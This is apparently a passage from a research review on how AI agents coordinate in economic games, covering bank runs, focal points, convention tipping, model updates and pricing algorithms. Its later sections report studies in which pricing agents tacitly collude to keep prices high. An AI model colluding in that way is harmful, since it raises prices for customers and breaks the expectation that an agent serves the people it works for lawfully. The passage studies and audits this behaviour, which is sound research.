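In theory, agents with poor signals should rely more on what they knew beforehand. The average θ of 50 is far above the cost of 18, so these agents should attack even at fairly low signals. The slowest learners moved in this direction, but not far enough. With a signal error of 20, they attacked only at signals above about 27, while the theoretical threshold is 18. Yang shows that each agent could have earned more by lowering its threshold while the others kept theirs, so they had not reached an equilibrium.

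Yang's explanation is that an attack at a low signal fails whenever the partner doesn't attack. A few failures lower the learner's estimate of the value of attacking at that signal, so it stops trying. Its partner's attacks then fail more often, which makes the partner more cautious too.

As the error rose from 0 to 20, the fastest learners' threshold rose by 22 points, whereas the theory predicts a fall of almost 18. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest 22 payoffs make up about 90 per cent of an estimate, compared with the latest 230 at a rate of 0.01. Attacking has a variable payoff and holding back always pays 0, so fast learners are probably showing the hot stove effect again. A forecaster who knew the payoffs and the signals but not the learning rate could not predict even the direction of the change.

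People differed from both the theory and the slow learners. When they knew θ, they attacked once it reached about 22, close to the payoff-dominant threshold of 18. When their signals were poor, they became more cautious. Yang reports that Szkup and Trevino attribute this to pessimism about whether others will take the risk. People's thresholds also varied much more, with a standard deviation of between 6 and 9 points, compared with about 1 across sessions for slow Q-learners. A forecast calibrated on people would therefore be a poor guide to these programs, and vice versa.

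### Public and irrelevant signals

Since public signals can bring back multiple equilibria, publishing information might make attacks harder to predict. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this with human players in 2004. According to Yang, players' thresholds were about 2 to 4 points lower with a public signal than with private ones, and the spread of thresholds was a third to a half smaller. People seem to have used the public signal to coordinate more successfully than the theory guarantees.

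The thresholds of Yang's slow Q-learners varied more across sessions when signals were public. For an error of 20, their standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the average threshold rose from 27 to 32. Although the theory allows multiple equilibria, the outcomes stayed in a narrow band because sessions that began with the same training schedule ended in nearly the same place.

Yang also gave learners signals unrelated to θ. When both learners received the same irrelevant signal, they attacked whatever its value. Yang concludes that AI speculators are susceptible to market sentiment. But if a learner always attacks, the signal isn't affecting its choice, and attacking is reasonable when the only information available is that θ averages 50 and an attack costs 18. The results are more worrying when each learner received a separate irrelevant signal, because some attacked at low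 values and held back at high ones, a pattern with no basis in the payoffs.

### Matching on a name

In the fund and currency games, payoffs give agents some reason to prefer one equilibrium. In some other games, the equilibria have identical payoffs and differ only in their labels. Suppose two agents each name a city and win if they name the same one. Any city they both name is an equilibrium, and neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts which one they will name. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve such problems with focal points, which are answers that stand out for reasons other than payoffs, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris.

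*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models and 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group of people simply answered. A second group won a bonus for matching a random partner's answer, and a third won a bonus for giving a different answer from their partner's. The models received similar instructions but no money, and answered each question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two answers matched.

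| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Try to match | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Try to differ | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model often agree even when they have no reason to, which Ballestero and colleagues call primary monoculture. But models also change their answers when they are trying to match. The number 1 made up 6 per cent of answers when they were just answering and 79 per cent when they were trying to match, while the letter E rose from the fifth most common answer to about half of all answers. Incentives made little difference to how often copies of Gemma3-27B agreed, which was 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three conditions, including the one where agreement meant losing.

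Giving different answers is harder for copies of a model because the same reasoning leads them to the same "unusual" answer. The models could produce many answers, and when Ballestero and colleagues told each one to list up to 100 and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. If just one of the two used this method, agreement fell to 4 per cent, the same as for people. Raising the temperature also helped copies to differ but made them worse at matching. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy changed agreement by only about 2 percentage points. An operator that wants agents to spread out, such as sellers who each do best in a market without the other, would therefore do better to add randomness or mix models than to explain the situation to them.

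Language models do less well when the focal point depends on culture. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in each of Amsterdam and Nottingham. In their main comparison, seven models agreed more than people did when simply picking an answer. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

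More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is useless for coordination when the options appear in random order. Asking the models to choose what was most salient to humans also made little difference, but asking for the most culturally relevant option brought them to the human level or above. As with private signals in the fund game, a hint about how to choose helped more than extra reasoning.

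### The same model can match on cities and split over redemptions

DeepSeek-R1, from the same line of models as the ECB investors, was among the 16 models in the matching experiment. Its copies agreed 75 per cent of the time when they tried to match, so it may seem odd that a model that coordinates this well fails in a game with only two actions.

Part of the difference comes from how the experiments measure success. Suppose 85 per cent of a large group stays in the fund and 15 per cent redeems. Two members chosen at random then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 per cent. That much agreement would be remarkable when agents are naming a city, but in the fund game it would appear as a partial run. Because the fund game has only two actions, even an evenly divided group would agree half the time.

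The tasks also pose different problems. A model naming a city only has to find the most prominent answer, and no answer is riskier than another. In the fund game, "stay" stands out because it can lead to the best outcome for everyone, and "redeem" stands out because it is safe. Copies that agree on all the facts can still disagree about which of these reasons the others will follow. Shared training makes models likely to find the same prominent answer when there is one, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two good arguments. Private signals helped because they led all the copies to reason about each other in the same way.

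The joining example involves the same conflict between the best outcome and the safe choice, so high agreement between copies on open questions is weak evidence that they would all join a platform. The operator would need to test the copies on the joining decision.

### Limits of the experiments

These experiments use fixed payoffs, which agents are either told in full or learn over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Real investors rarely have either advantage. The language models in the fund game also made only one decision each, with no memory, no real money and no chance to talk, so the experiment can't show whether they would reach a common outcome through repeated play. With experience, a partial run might become a full one or stop.

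The studies also covered a narrow range of agents. The fund experiment used one language model from 2025 and a basic form of Q-learning that stores a separate estimate for each situation. Yang's game had only two learners. Neither study mixed Q-learners with language models, although a real market could contain both. In the fund game, Q-learners that redeemed because of past defaults would lower everyone else's payoff from staying, and it is unclear whether language models would anticipate this.

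The hardest limitation to remove comes from the prompts. A description precise enough to test a theory may also reveal which theory the experimenters have in mind, and a language model's training data probably include many papers on global games. Describing the game in everyday language, as Anand and colleagues did, is a good safeguard, but they did so only for the game without private signals. They suggest repeating this with signals, and expect the models' beliefs to vary more if the prompt doesn't explain how the signals arise.

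## How have AI agents responded to price changes, new rules and committed minorities?

Some recent experiments changed a price, a rule or part of the population and recorded how language-model agents reacted. When a forecast fails, the agents may have moved to an equilibrium the forecaster didn't expect, or they may not have reached one. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to begin with a game that has only one equilibrium.

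### A price change with one equilibrium

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with 50 GPT-5 agents. Each agent has its own value θ for joining, from 0 to 49, and gets θ + βN − p if it joins, where N is the number of participants and p is the price. The strength of the network effect, β, is 0.25 (weak) or 0.75 (strong). At each price, every agent predicted how many would join. The benchmark is the equilibrium in which all agents correctly expect the same number of participants.

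If N agents join, they are the ones with the highest values, so the most reluctant of them has a value of 50 − N. It breaks even when 50 − N + βN = p, which gives

N = (50 − p)/(1 − β).

Each extra participant raises the benefit of joining by β, but the next agent's own value is lower by 1. Since β is below 1, the gain from joining falls as N grows and reaches zero only once. In the joining example, agents are identical, so nothing offsets the growing benefit and there are two stable outcomes. Rounding to whole agents can make neighbouring totals equilibria too, at most two with weak network effects and four with strong ones. This could explain a miss of at most three agents.

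The actual errors were larger. When the agents had no history of earlier rounds, the root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) was 6.7 agents with weak network effects and 14.0 with strong ones. An agent that answered "25" at every price would have had an error of 17.1.

The agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. They predicted the direction of the response correctly but underestimated its size, especially when the response was large. A price cut of 1 should bring in 1.33 agents when β is 0.25 and 4 when β is 0.75. These figures follow from Vives's multiplier, with β as the slope of the best response.

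An agent whose expectation is off by e misjudges its payoff by βe, so it chooses wrongly only if its own value is within βe of the break-even point. An error of 6.7 with weak effects would mislead one or two agents, while an error of 14 with strong effects would mislead about ten.

Liu and colleagues then let agents see earlier rounds, using the same six prices in different orders.

| Order of prices | Weak effects, shortest memory | Weak effects, longest memory | Strong effects, shortest memory | Strong effects, longest memory |
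|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Zigzag, narrowing | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Zigzag, widening | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Long memory helped on every path, but less on most of the zigzag ones. With the shortest memory, agents on a zigzag path did worse than agents with no history, likely in part because the last round was a poor guide to the next. On the narrowing zigzag path, equilibrium participation went 0, 50, 10, 40, 20, 30, so an agent that repeated the previous total would have missed by up to 50, compared with 10 on a steady path.

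The paper's setup gives the memory lengths as one, three and six rounds, but its results give them as one, seven and thirteen, even though each run lasted only six rounds. The comparison between short and long memory probably still holds, but an operator can't use these figures to decide how many rounds to show the agents. The regression uses 7,800 predictions, which is exactly 26 conditions times 6 prices times 50 agents. Each condition therefore seems to have been run only once, and the results don't show how much they would vary between runs.

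A rule for selecting among equilibria would not have improved the forecast here, because the agents' expectations were not in equilibrium. Bounds over all equilibria would have been narrow but wrong.

### New rules for a bank, a borrower and a crowdfunded project

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) changed the rules instead. They tested seven models in three settings, and all agents in an episode ran on the same model.

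In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. A withdrawn deposit pays 1, and one left until the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it meets most withdrawals by selling assets for 0.85 that would be worth 1.131 at maturity. With these numbers, the bank becomes insolvent once about 8.5 of the 15 units deposited have been withdrawn, so roughly nine depositors must withdraw for it to fail.

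In the debt setting, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans, which fall due at different times. In the crowdfunding setting, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14, and they get their money back if it never launches.

Fu and colleagues compared play without any mechanism to play under three new rules:

- Paid commitments let the bank, borrower or founder offer money to participants who bind themselves not to leave.
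- Unpaid agreements ask for the same promise without payment, and signers can leave after one round's notice.
- Coalitions let participants organize their own group, whose members commit their funds and see each other's positions.

The simulator enforced the commitments. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in failure.

| Rule | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
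| No mechanism | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid agreements | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalitions | 26% | 43% | 14% |

All three rules (coalitions, unpaid agreements and paid commitments) reduced failures in every setting. Coalitions did best in bank runs, and unpaid agreements did best in debt rollover. In crowdfunding, paid commitments launched the most projects, but coalitions produced the highest total payoff.

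The finding that coalitions work better in bank runs and agreements work better for debt rests on few episodes. Each model played five per setting and rule, so each figure in the table covers 35. Coalitions saved one more bank than agreements did, and agreements saved two more borrowers than coalitions did. Fu and colleagues re-ran four of the models under better and worse financial conditions, and the same rules did better in these two settings, which gives the finding some support. The evidence that a coalition works better than no mechanism in bank runs is much stronger, since 26 banks survived with a coalition and 8 survived without any mechanism.

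Averages also hide large differences between models. With Claude Sonnet 5, adding coalitions raised the number of episodes in which the bank survived from zero to five out of five, but with GPT-5.6 Terra the number stayed at zero. DeepSeek's agents never lost a bank, even without a mechanism, but the only debt episodes they didn't lose were four of the five with coalitions.

Episodes in which participants committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when they committed 10 per cent or less. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because once depositors have locked about 6.5 of the bank's 15 units, withdrawing the rest can't make it insolvent while the commitments last. Under coalitions, depositors committed 6.35 units on average in the first round alone. This resembles a subsidy that removes the bad equilibrium,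 but it relies on depositors' promises instead of money.

But uncommitted depositors also behaved differently. They reported a withdrawal probability that stayed near 20 per cent under coalitions and rose towards 53 per cent without a mechanism. Some of this difference may come from better information, because news about commitments could reach agents in the same round, while ordinary financial news arrived one round late. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the commitments themselves.

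Paying for commitments was less effective than it sounds, because the bank's promised payments counted as debts and so brought insolvency closer.

Improving payoffs alone saved few banks. In one re-run, Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and more valuable assets, which raised the number of withdrawals needed for insolvency from about 9 to 12. Without a mechanism, only 3 of 20 banks survived, compared with 1 of 20 for the same models under the original conditions. When they weakened the bank so that four withdrawals would make it insolvent, 15 of 20 still survived with coalitions. An operator who looked only at the number of withdrawals needed for insolvency would have expected more banks to survive after the first change and fewer after the second.

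The design may exaggerate the failures, because depositors reported a probability of withdrawing and the simulator then drew the action at random. A depositor that reports 7 per cent in every round has a 58 per cent chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so a bank whose depositors all reported 7 per cent would fail about half the time. The depositors couldn't allow for this because nobody told them how many rounds there were.

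### When the public record is wrong

Rules about information can also go wrong if the published information is false. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Be Careful Who You Trust* with a stag hunt, a game in which a risky action is rewarded only if enough others take it. In their main setting, five agents choose in turn. "Stag" has a payoff of 4 if at least three agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while "Hare" always has a payoff of 2. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the outcome.

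The group succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 per cent with four. Most of this drop came directly from the simulator reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator reverses three of those choices, only two Stags remain and the group fails. Based on the agents' original choices, the groups would have succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 78 per cent with four.

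Honest agents were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when the visible share of Stag choices was 10 points higher. Their choices matched a simple rule 83 per cent of the time. The rule picks Stag when the visible share is high enough for Stag to have the higher expected payoff, which means at least 39 per cent in the five-agent game. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, matching the rule only about 62 per cent of the time.

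The five-agent game had no runs without corruption, so the effect of the first corrupted agent is unknown. The experiment also always changed the record and the outcome together, so it can't show what false reports would do if the agents' real actions still determined the outcome. An operator with a faulty participation counter would face that case.

### How many committed agents does it take to overturn a convention?

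A policy can also change the population by adding committed agents, which never adapt. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that leads the rest of a group to abandon its convention.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two agents drawn at random from a group each pick a name. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last few rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a group. Groups of 24 still agreed on a single name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

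The payoffs favoured neither of the two names, Q and M, and single agents with no memory chose them almost equally often. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 70B settled on M, as did 26 of 40 groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias appeared as agents built up different histories. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas one that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

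The critical mass was lopsided as well. The table shows how many committed agents overturned an established convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the group drifted from Q to M without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 per cent for humans in a similar laboratory game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold is close to that, but the thresholds in the table vary too much for the human figure to be a safe default for language models.

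In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that group size matters too, with larger groups being more predictable. They recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible short history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the groups grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

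A pilot with two dozen agents may therefore give mixed results where a full deployment would give the same result every time. A forecaster can predict a single result for a large group even though the payoffs favour neither outcome, but must first measure how the agents respond.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect tipping* that the critical mass also changes with group size before levelling off in large groups. They estimated it for every pair among eight emotion words, using a mathematical model of very large groups based on the same kind of measured responses. In groups of agents all running one DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of committed agents could shift a convention from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse shift took more than 63 per cent. The thresholds for "joy" and "anger" were closer, at 21 per cent in one direction and 29 per cent in the other. A convention of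 "trust" changed to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no number of them could change it back.

These results suggest that a convention's strength depends on the alternatives to it. "Joy" is hard to displace with "sadness" but much easier to displace with "anger". Making a third word available could also raise or lower the critical mass, even when no committed agent promoted that word. This fits Weidenholzer's warning that an added action can change which equilibrium a theory selects.

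Any measured critical mass depends on how long the experimenter waits. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most groups 30 rounds to switch, while the 2026 model allowed up to 1,000. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, illustrate the problem with simple programs that copy the majority of their recent neighbours. When the committed agents could move around the network, they eventually converted everyone in many of the configurations, so the time this took was the more useful measure. Movement shortened that time most. Language models may not follow such a simple rule, but a report that a convention survived a committed minority of 10 per cent should still give the number of rounds.

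All the names in these naming games are equally good, so the games don't measure how agents weigh their attachment to a label against differences in payoff. On a platform where joining has a cost, both would affect the agents' choices.

### Reversing the change

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked for hysteresis in groups of 50 language-model agents. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions on an issue and stated which of two opinions it supported. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

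In nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent supports the first opinion followed one curve:

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, β now measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. This is the same curve as the noisy joining rule from the theory of learning, with σ = 1/(4β) and a net cost of (1 − h)/2. There are therefore two stable outcomes only when β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. For example, when β is 2, h must be between about −0.27 and 0.27.

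The curve could be used to forecast group behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h to individual agents' answers, then started groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion that the agents' language model disfavoured. The groups mostly stayed there when the theory predicted two stable outcomes and moved to the favoured opinion when it predicted only one. The theory predicted two stable outcomes for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30 per cent with the ChatGPT model they tested.

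To test for hysteresis, they added agents with fixed opinions and later removed them. On a question about gender, the group changed its opinion and kept the new one after these agents were removed. On renewable energy, where the theory predicts a single stable outcome, the group returned to its original opinion. They also raised and lowered the number of agents with fixed opinions step by step, and found that the group's opinion at a given number depended on whether that number was rising or falling.

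That loop is weaker evidence than the removal test. If a step in this experiment is one agent's update, as in their other simulations, each agent reconsidered only about once between changes. A slow response can produce a loop even without a second equilibrium. The GPT-5 price experiment showed a similar lag. When prices fell steadily, agents kept expecting too few participants, even with a long memory, although the game had only one equilibrium. An operator who sees different behaviour as the price rises and falls can test whether the group is stuck by holding the price still for a while.

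Experiments with people have tested hysteresis with real incentives. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) had groups of four play employees of a firm whose output depended on whoever worked least. Each unit of effort cost an employee 5, and each unit of the group's lowest effort earned everyone a bonus that started at 6. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all four employees choose it, and most groups fell to a low level. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14.

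Neither main theory would have predicted much change from this. Best response predicts no change in a group at the lowest effort, because an employee who works harder alone still loses 5 per unit. A global game with very little noise also predicts no change. An employee at the cut-off considers it equally likely that none, one, two or all three of the others will work hard. Only the last case earns the bonus, so the bonus would have to exceed 20 to make up for the one-in-four chance of getting it.

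Effort rose anyway, and large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones. This suggests that participants took the change partly as a signal to try again together, which would support Myerson's point about attention. When the experimenters later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there, so among these participants a history of high effort was harder to reverse than a history of low effort.

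*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2015) varied the cost of effort in a similar game. People worked harder at a given cost if the cost had risen to that level than if it had fallen to it. A forecast based only on the current cost would have been the same for both groups.

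## What happens to the forecast when the agents themselves are updated?

Cutting the cost of joining a platform from 0.7 to 0.4 changes one known number, but replacing the model that runs the agents can change their preferences, their beliefs about how many others will join, the mistakes they make and how much of the past they take into account. If all of these change at once, we can't tell from the result which one affected the outcome.

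An update also reaches every copy of a model at the same time. In the earlier example, independent mistakes by 50 agents would take about 10¹³ periods to fill an empty platform. An update that makes all 50 expect the others to join would fill it in one period. An update can also give every copy the same fault. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that when agents with correlated errors act on the same market, each round of errors changes the conditions for the next.

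Scores on capability tests are a poor guide to these changes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Coordination scores varied little, from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation fell across three generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent, and rose across three generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3 to 28.5 to 56.8 per cent. A forecaster who extrapolated from one company's history would have got the direction wrong for the other. The similar coordination scores are only mildly reassuring, because two generations can coordinate equally well on different equilibria.

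### Which parts of a forecast survive?

Forecasts based on dominance require the weakest assumptions about the new agents. They hold as long as the new agents have the same preferences as the old ones and avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. In the example of 100 markets, the bounds on participation therefore stay at 20 and 70 per cent if an update does not change the costs.

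An estimated selection rule is much less likely to still hold after the update. The narrower forecast of 45 per cent relied on how often the old agents had filled the undecided markets. If one new model serves all 50 of those markets, they may also all fill or all stay unfilled, so participation would be either 20 or 70 per cent, not near 45. Other measured quantities, such as the randomness of agents' choices or the critical mass needed to overturn a convention, also need to be measured again. Flint and colleagues warn that new models arriving on agent platforms such as Moltbook could make a population vulnerable to manipulation that it previously resisted.

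The theorem on the direction of change is of little use for predicting the effect of an update to the agents. It applies to policies that strengthen every agent's incentive to take an action, but an update may strengthen that incentive for some agents and weaken it for others.

Even the dominance argument needs to be tested on each new model. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had each model play 100 separate one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In this game, a player that cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, and o1, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version 3 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, cooperating 100 times without extended reasoning and 96 times with it. These models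 are old now, but the test is easy to repeat. An operator can give a new model decisions in which one action is best whatever others do, and count how often it takes another. If the count is high, the forecast fails, whether the model is making mistakes or cares about the other player's payoff.

### High prices that depended on the partner

Pricing algorithms are the best-studied case of agents changing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. Sellers competing for a single period would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs settled well above 1.47 without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for one period, the other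 cut its price as well, and then both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment that sustained the collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) audited this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods each and then switched off learning. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the programs averaged 0.669 with their training partners, or a price of about 1.77. They then randomly matched programs from different training runs 2,000 times, and the index fell to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had reached the same price, so a shared price level was not enough to keep prices high.

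The collapse results from the way the programs learn. Each program is a table that gives a price for each of the 225 possible combinations of last period's two prices. As random exploration fades, a pair of programs visits only a few of those combinations, and the remaining entries stay close to arbitrary. A program with a new partner soon reaches combinations that it rarely visited during training.

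The punishment was also a weaker deterrent than it appeared. Forcing a price rise led to a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as undercutting did. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best longer plan against the partner's fixed strategy would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy, so these pairs were not in equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because neither program tried the profitable deviations. An update that makes one program try them could therefore end the high prices, even if nothing else in the market changes.

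The audit tested re-pairing with learning switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect retraining to destroy coordination too, but they didn't test this. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired programs that kept learning. The programs' extra profit dropped from 85 per cent of the gap between competition and monopoly to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If sellers change prices once an hour, 10,000 periods is more than a year. The best forecast for an update to one of two Q-learning sellers is therefore that prices will fall quickly, then slowly and partly recover.

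Other learners may recover faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a newer kind that learns from many past observations at once and generalizes to nearby prices. It could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, against about a million for Q-learning. In 36 per cent of cases, undercutting for one period was unprofitable. Frick treats this as evidence that the high prices are mutual best responses, but most of the pairs in the audit also passed a one-period test and then failed the more demanding one.

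Agents outside pricing can depend on their training partners too. *["Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination]* is an early example from a cooperative card game.

That paper, from 2020, describes agents that play well with the partners they trained with but fail with agents trained separately by the same method. A training method that discourages arbitrary conventions greatly improved their play with unfamiliar partners. By contrast, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with agents from the other runs as with their own training partners. Roads and the need to avoid collisions probably leave less room for arbitrary conventions than a pricing game does. An operator can find out which case applies by running the new version against the old one before release.

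### Learners that cannot collude

If an update replaces one kind of learner with another, theory can sometimes give a firmer forecast. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study learners that almost never take an action if one particular alternative would have earned more in nearly every past period. They prove that when all players learn this way, the players almost always choose actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions. In a two-seller market of the kind Calvano and colleagues used, only prices close to the competitive price survive.

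The earlier example of two firms choosing output shows how the elimination works. Each firm's best output is half the difference between 9 and its rival's output.

1. Even with no rival, producing more than 4.5 is never worthwhile.
2. Against a rival that produces at most 4.5, a firm should produce at least 2.25.
3. Against a rival that produces at least 2.25, it should produce at most 3.375.
4. Against a rival that produces at most 3.375, it should produce at least 2.81.

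The fourth step rules out the collusive output of 2.25 each, and further steps converge on the competitive output of 3 each. Learners that explore less when satisfied can settle near 2.25 in the same market. Replacing them with domination-avoiding learners would therefore lower the price from about 10.5 to about 9, even though the payoff function stays the same.

Several standard methods belong to this class, including fictitious play. The common guarantee that a learner does almost as well as the best single action in hindsight is not enough, since Nisan and Zerah construct learners that meet it and still collude. Q-learners fall outside the class because they count future payoffs. A Q-learner may reject a price cut that would raise its immediate profit if it has learned that low profits follow. Language models instructed to maximize long-run profit presumably fall outside the class for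 the same reason. The theorem also requires every seller to use a method in this class, so it gives no guarantee when only one seller updates.

### When firms choose the update strategically

Firms may consider their rivals' reactions when they choose pricing software. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, model this choice as a game. Each seller picks a type of pretrained strategy and a rule for adapting it, then meets an unfamiliar rival for a limited time. When sellers had equal costs, all three families of algorithm tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion. Among Q-learners, collusion weakened when sellers interacted for less time or had unequal costs.

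*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) isolates one setting, the learning rate. In its example, two firms each charge a high or a low price. Both earn 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other gets −3. Whichever price its rival charges, a firm earns more with the low price, by 1 if the rival's price is high and by 2 if it is low. Each firm's algorithm gradually shifts towards the low price, and does so faster when the gain is larger.

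A firm that raises its algorithm's learning rate gains from undercutting its rival sooner. But its lower price also makes the rival's algorithm shift to the low price faster, which ends the period of high prices. If both algorithms start with a 90 per cent probability of charging the high price and the discount rate is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose a learning rate of about 0.48. Prices then take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low level, compared with 1.2 if both firms chose a rate of 1.

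This restraint depends on strategic complements. If a firm instead gains more by undercutting a high-price rival than a low-price one, it always prefers a faster algorithm. Prices end up low in both cases, so the long-run forecast holds for any learning rate, but the forecast of when prices will fall depends on the rate. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if one firm's update leads its rival to change its own settings, because the measured effect of the update then includes the effect of the rival's change.

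### When one model advises several players

When agents share models, the equilibria themselves can change. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a population whose members meet in many separate games and follow the advice of a few language models. Each model aims to maximize its clients' total payoff. Nobody knows which model advises the other players in a game.

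If each model advises clients in only one role, such as buyers, the possible outcomes in a single round are the ordinary equilibria of the game. The model can advise buyers to take a better deal without hurting any of its clients, since none of them are sellers. New equilibria can arise only if one model advises several roles in the same interaction, because one client's gain may then be another's loss.

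Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Without shared advice, both defect. If one model advises 90 per cent of the clients in each role and another advises 10 per cent, then in the only equilibrium the model with more clients advises cooperation and the other advises defection.

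The large model's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. They would average −4 with instructions from the model to defect in both roles, and −2.7 with instructions to cooperate in one role and defect in the other. The small model's clients average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, because they mostly meet cooperators. They would get −2 if they all cooperated.

The result depends on market shares, so a change in shares can act as a policy change. The first two rows below use the same payoffs with different shares and include only equilibria in which no agent randomizes.

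| Models and their shares | Advice in equilibrium | Average payoff of all clients |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with 20% each | All advise defection | −4 |
| Two models with 50% each | Both tell the same role to cooperate and the other to defect | −2.5 |
| Two models with 90% and 10% | The large one advises cooperation, the small one defection | −2.11 |

A merger between model providers could therefore move a population from defection to cooperation without changing anyone's payoffs. With two equal models, either role could be the one that cooperates. This gives two such equilibria, so the forecaster again faces a selection problem. Although size can be a disadvantage for a model's clients, Shaki and colleagues find that the larger model's clients do better in a game that rewards players for being in the majority.

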